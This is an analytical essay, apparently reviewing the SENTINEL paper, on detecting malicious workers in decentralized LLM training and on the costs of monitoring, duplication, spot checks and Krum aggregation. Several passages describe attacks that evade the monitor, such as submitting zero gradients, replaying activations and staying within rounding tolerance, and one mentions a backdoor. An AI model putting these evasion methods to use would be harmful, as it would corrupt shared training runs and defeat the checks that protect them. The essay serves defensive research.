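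A worker could, for example, skip work that the verifiers never see. The matrix multiplications that dominate a layer's computation divide into three roughly equal parts: the forward pass, the activation gradient for the previous stage, and the worker's own parameter gradient. The worker can do the first two correctly, skip the third, and submit zeros to the all-reduce. Every signal that the monitor checks is then correct. If one of eight replicas does this, the stage learns from 84 passages per step instead of 96, which would be hard to notice in the loss. The other participants must do the missing work or accept slower progress.

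Robust aggregation can turn this minor loss into a serious one. Suppose the noise in each honest parameter gradient is six times as long as the true gradient, and one lazy worker sends an array of zeros. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 72 times the true gradient's squared length, while the squared distance from the zeros to each honest gradient is only about 37 times that length squared. Krum would therefore choose the zeros and the stage would stop learning, whereas averaging would have reduced the update by only an eighth.

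A worker could also process only every second batch and send each result twice. The repeated activation is only one step old and was computed from real text with almost the current weights, so its distance from the reference should be similar to that of an honest worker's activation. But it is still wrong, because the later stages process an activation from one text while the last stage scores the predictions against another. When workers sent activations from 100 steps earlier without any checks, the loss rose to 7.68. Most of that damage probably came from the mismatch between texts, which is just as large after one step.

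Replaying recent activations would be the clearest exception to the rule that harmful attacks get caught, but nobody has shown that it works. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested old activations only with a delay of 100 steps, by which time the model has changed noticeably. For activation gradients they also tried much shorter delays, and detection stayed high. The reason is unclear, since a recent gradient should look normal too. Detection may also stay high for activations at short delays.

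Penalties help against free-riders only if the missing work is detected. Recomputation would expose a repeated activation the first time it checked one.

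## What does each method cost for a model with billions of parameters?

Recomputing an output takes far more computation than testing its statistics. But computation may not be the main constraint on home internet connections, where sending a large model's activation to the next stage can take many times as long as producing it. The coordinator also has to pay for every machine it trusts.

The four-billion-parameter model of Dolatabadi and colleagues is a good test case. Between stages, each token is represented by 3,072 numbers, the model's width. The model has 22 stages of one layer each, and each stage has eight replicas, so the grid has 176 workers. Each pipeline processes 12 passages of 1,024 tokens per step. If the first stage and the last two are honest, as in the standard setup, 19 stages with 152 workers need checking. The paper doesn't measure the overhead of verification in this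 grid, so the estimates have to come from the model's dimensions and some assumptions.

### Training grows faster than monitoring

A middle stage has fewer parameters than the average of 181 million across the 22 stages, because about 1.2 billion of the model's four billion parameters are in the large matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. The published dimensions imply about 127 million parameters per layer.

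By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass does twice as much. A middle stage therefore needs about

$$6\times127\text{ million}\approx764\text{ million}$$

operations per token, or 9.4 trillion for a worker's share of 12,288 tokens. A GPU that sustains 30 trillion operations per second, an assumed speed, would need 0.31 seconds. The rule leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which adds about 5% for passages this short. It also assumes that workers keep their intermediate results for the backward pass. SWARM workers don't, so they have to repeat the forward pass, which raises the count from six operations to eight.

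A verifier tests two arrays at each boundary, the activation and the activation gradient, and both grow with the width w. Updating the running average and calculating the three simpler distances takes roughly 20 operations per number. The sliced Wasserstein distance costs more, because the verifier projects the signal and the reference onto every random line, at two operations per number each. With J lines, the whole test takes about

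$$2w\,(20+4J)$$

operations per token. Sorting the projected values adds very little. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't say how many lines they use. With 50 lines, the test takes 1.35 million operations per token, or 0.18% of the training computation. With 10 lines it would take 0.05%, and with 500 lines 1.6%.

A layer of this design has about 13.5w² parameters, so the ratio of monitoring to training is

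$$\frac{2w\,(20+4J)}{6\times13.5\,w^2}=\frac{40+8J}{81\,w}$$

Doubling the model's width halves the monitor's share of the training computation. At a width of 8,192, the test with 50 lines would add 0.07% to the training computation. Putting several layers in each stage reduces the share further, because the verifier tests only what crosses a boundary between stages. Duplication adds 100% at any width and a 5% spot check adds 5%, because both repeat the training computation.

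Operation counts understate how long monitoring takes, because verifiers run on ordinary processors, which are much slower than GPUs. Testing one worker's share in both directions takes 16.6 billion operations. If a trainer with four virtual processor cores performs 50 billion operations per second, the test would take 0.33 seconds, slightly longer than the GPU needs for training. Monitoring workers that run at full speed would then require about one such trainer per worker. On slow connections, far fewer trainers are enough because the workers spend most of their time waiting for data.

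### Memory for weights and references

The weights, gradient and optimizer averages of a middle stage take about 2 gigabytes of memory in 32-bit format. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the total for a stage of a four-billion-parameter model at roughly 18 gigabytes. Most of the difference is probably intermediate results, which depend on the batch size. A duplicate worker needs the same amount of memory. A machine that only checks outputs needs the current weights, about half a gigabyte per stage, but no optimizer averages. It could hold the weights of all 19 open stages in under 10 gigabytes.

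The monitor needs two references per boundary, which together take about 0.3 gigabytes in 32-bit format. In SWARM, each trainer keeps references for every stage, or about 6.3 gigabytes for the 21 boundaries. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest running eight trainers on one machine, which would then need about 51 gigabytes for references alone. The machine would need a third of that with micro-batches of four passages, the size used in their SWARM run.

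### Slow links dominate the bill

One share's activation contains 37.7 million numbers, or 75 megabytes in 16-bit format, and takes 7.5 seconds to send at 80 megabits per second. If a batch moves through the pipeline in one piece, it needs 21 transfers forward and 21 back. These take 317 seconds, compared with about 7 seconds of computation by the GPUs at the 22 stages. Splitting the share into micro-batches lets the transfers overlap, but each middle worker still uploads 151 megabytes per share, which takes 15 seconds.

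If workers normally send their results directly to the next stage, placing a verifier between them turns each transfer into two. The workers' own connections carry no more data, but the extra transfer adds a delay if the verifier waits for the whole array. In the forward pass, the verifier can send data on as they arrive, because SENTINEL forwards even suspicious activations. In the backward pass, it must hold each activation gradient until the test finishes, since it may need to replace the gradient. For a batch sent in one piece, this wait adds about 159 seconds over 21 boundaries at 80 megabits per second.

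SWARM has no such extra transfer because its trainers already relay everything. However, its workers don't keep their inputs, so the trainer has to send each input again for the backward pass, and a middle worker downloads three arrays per share instead of two. IOTA also routes its traffic through a centre. According to Quinque and colleagues, miners upload their activations to storage, and all data go to a globally accessible database. A checking machine in such a system can fetch the inputs and outputs it needs without using the workers' connections again.

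Compression reduces the traffic, but the gain in speed can be much smaller than the reduction in data. In *Beyond Top-K*, Ramasinghe (2025) compressed the signals between stages by 90%, but training an 800-million-parameter model over simulated 80-megabit links became only twice as fast. He says this isn't enough, because internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre. Quinque and colleagues estimate that matching a data centre requires compression by a factor of about 100 to 300, and report factors of up to 128 in preliminary work.

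The *SENTINEL* experiments with compression use a later method that shrinks each array by a factor of 25. The sender subtracts the fixed part that encodes each token and its position, then multiplies the remainder by a matrix that leaves far fewer numbers per token. The receiver reverses both steps. The method is lossless only if the remainder lies in a subspace that sender and receiver share. On the four-billion-parameter model, it would cut a transfer from 7.5 to 0.3 seconds, about as long as the GPU spends on its share of the computation. Compression would take about 0.4% of the training computation.

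The monitor also needs less time and space, because it tests the compressed arrays. Testing one share at one boundary would take about 0.013 seconds instead of 0.33, and a trainer's references would shrink from 6.3 to about 0.25 gigabytes.

It is unknown whether detection works with compression at this size, since Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the combination only on the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The monitor caught every attacker in ten of the twelve attacks on that model, three quarters of the attackers in one, and none in the other. The final losses were between 4.25 and 4.32, although each step used more than five times as much text as in the standard runs. Without compression, two mixture-of-experts models reached clean losses of 3.63 and 3.39 on the same dataset. They differ from the compressed model in design and learning rate, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from compression.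 *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that a public decentralized run has used the compression method, which shows that the method works outside the laboratory but not that a monitor works with it.

### What Krum adds to the all-reduce

Robust aggregation needs very little computation. To compare a stage's eight parameter gradients, Krum calculates 28 distances between vectors of 127 million numbers, which takes about 11 billion operations. Training the stage on all eight shares takes 75 trillion operations. Krum's operation count also stays the same however much text goes into a step.

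Its traffic depends on who collects the gradients. One gradient is 255 megabytes in 16-bit format. In an efficient all-reduce among d replicas, each one sends

$$\frac{2(d-1)}{d}$$

times the size of its gradient and receives the same amount. With eight replicas, that is 446 megabytes in each direction, or about 45 seconds at 80 megabits per second. The replicas never see one another's complete gradients, only parts and partial sums, so they can't calculate Krum's distances.

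If a trusted aggregator runs Krum, each replica uploads its gradient once and downloads the result, which takes about 51 seconds. This adds little time for the workers, but the aggregators receive 45 gigabytes per step from the 22 stages and send the same amount back, not counting the vocabulary matrices. Without an aggregator, every replica could collect the other seven gradients and run Krum itself. Each would then download 1.8 gigabytes, four times as much as in the all-reduce, and wait about three minutes. The replicas would also need to ensure that a malicious replica sends everybody the same gradient.

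The table compares the extra costs for one middle stage with eight replicas over one training step, without compression. Memory leaves out intermediate results.

| Method | Computation | Memory | Traffic | Trusted machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 75 trillion operations (100%) | 16 GB for the copies | 2.4 GB to and from the copies | A node that compares outputs |
| 5% spot check | 3.8 trillion (5%) | 0.5 GB for weights | 0.12 GB, plus 0.5 GB for updated weights | About 0.4 GPUs |
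| Krum | 0.01 trillion (0.01%) | 2 GB for eight gradients | 4.1 GB in place of 3.6 GB for the all-reduce | An aggregator |
| Monitoring | 0.13 trillion (0.2%) | 0.3 GB for references | None if trainers relay everything, otherwise 1.2 GB | Verifiers without GPUs |

### Prices and published speeds

Monitoring and spot checks are closer in cost than the operation counts suggest. Dolatabadi and colleagues price a cloud worker that can train one stage of a four-billion-parameter model at $1.212 an hour, and a trainer at $0.154 an hour. With 32 trainers for 128 workers, as in the SWARM run, the trainers would add 3.2% to the cost of the workers.

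With the same ratio, the grid of 176 workers would need 44 trainers, costing about $7 an hour in total. A 5% spot check of the 152 workers at the open stages would need about eight trusted GPUs, costing about $10 an hour in total. Duplicating those workers would cost $184 an hour if the coordinator had to rent the copies. The paper argues that monitoring comes essentially "for free" in SWARM because the system already uses trainers. That is fair as long as the trainers' processors have spare capacity. But spot checks also benefit from the trainers, which already hold the inputs and outputs that a checking machine needs.

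The estimate for spot checks assumes that the comparison tolerates rounding differences. If the coordinator made all workers use reproducible arithmetic instead, the slowdown that Arun and colleagues measured on an A100 would reduce the network's throughput by 40%, making the overhead of a 5% check much larger than estimated.

The price of renting a trainer also excludes the charge for sending data. Without compression, the trainers would send the workers about 38 gigabytes in every training step of the four-billion-parameter model. At an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte leaving the cloud, 5,000 steps would cost about $9,500, as much as renting the 44 trainers for two months. Compressing the data by a factor of 25 would reduce that to about $380. The charge comes from relaying data centrally, so a SWARM network with central trainers would incur it even without a monitor, but a network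 in which workers send data directly to one another would not.

In the only published comparison of speeds, Dolatabadi and colleagues list 12,966 tokens per second for *SENTINEL* and 6,483 for the duplication scheme of Lu and colleagues. The second number was probably calculated rather than measured, because it is exactly half of the first and the paper introduces the comparison with the word "conceptually". The comparison also doesn't show how much monitoring slows training, because it doesn't include the speed of the same run with the monitor switched off.

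The paper doesn't report that speed. It describes the overhead as minimal and says that verification doesn't impede throughput, but gives no measured difference in running time for any of its models. The operation counts make a small overhead plausible for wide models on slow networks, but they can't replace a measurement, because real delays also depend on how well the software overlaps testing with transfers.

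The four-billion-parameter run could not measure network overhead because Dolatabadi and colleagues simulated all 176 workers on eight H100 GPUs, 22 per GPU, so no signal crossed the internet. They limited the batch size to fit their hardware. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations per second, training on the run's 0.5 billion tokens would take little more than an hour. The run shows how well the monitor's detection works at that width and depth, but not what happens when trainers have to relay and test 75-megabyte arrays from volunteers for weeks.

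### Monitoring first, recomputing when in doubt

A coordinator can combine the cheap test with the reliable one. The monitor tests every signal, and a trusted GPU recomputes an output when the monitor raises an alarm. It also recomputes a random share q of the outputs, so that a worker can't escape by looking normal. If monitoring costs a share m of the training computation and the monitor raises alarms for a share a of the outputs, the expected total is

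$$m+q+(1-q)\,a$$

With m = 0.18% and 1% each for random checks and alarms, the total is about 2.2% of the training computation. Recomputation for the 19 open stages would take about three trusted GPUs, which together with the 44 trainers would cost about $10 an hour. Raising the random share to 5% would bring the total to 6.1%. These figures count a full recomputation for every alarm, but an alarm about an activation requires only the forward pass, which is a third of the work and takes about 0.1 seconds.

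The main benefit is that the coordinator no longer has to ban workers on the basis of alarms alone. A failed recomputation is much stronger evidence than a statistical violation, so the coordinator could ban a worker after one failure instead of waiting for five violations. An honest worker with unusual text would pass the check and stay in the training run. Recomputation could have cleared the 25 honest workers that the monitor banned in the 1.2-billion-parameter experiment with old activations. False alarms would waste only computing time, so the coordinator could also set much stricter limits than it could with the monitor alone.

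Recomputation can also save the tainted batch. Once the trusted GPU has the correct activation, the trainer can send it to the next stage in place of the false one. The later stages then work with a correct input, and the verifiers don't need to infer which abnormal outputs the first one caused. If a small distortion triggers an alarm at an honest worker further downstream, the trusted GPU can recheck the earlier stages one by one until it finds the false output. This requires stored activations, which the trainer already has in SWARM.

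An attacker could try to overload the checking machines by raising many alarms at once. Suppose three of the eight workers at each open stage send obviously false activations in the same step. Checking them would require 57 forward recomputations, which three GPUs could finish in about two seconds. All 57 workers would then be removed, so the attacker would need new identities to repeat the attack.

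The random checks can catch errors the monitor misses, such as reversed signs in activation gradients. With q = 1%, a trusted GPU would expose a worker that always cheats after 100 false outputs on average, and within 300 with 95% probability. Each worker in the SWARM run handled about 16 micro-batches per step, so 100 outputs correspond to about six steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test random checks combined with the monitor, so their results don't show how much damage those outputs would do before a check exposed the worker.

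Some attacks would still go undetected. A worker that sends five normal-looking false outputs and then stops has a 95% chance of escaping a 1% random check. Changes within the rounding tolerance would also pass. Recomputation would reveal a backdoor like the one Gensyn describes only if the altered layers noticeably changed the outputs for ordinary training text. The coordinator would also have to collect 45 gigabytes of gradients per step and apply a robust aggregation rule such as Krum to guard against false parameter gradients.
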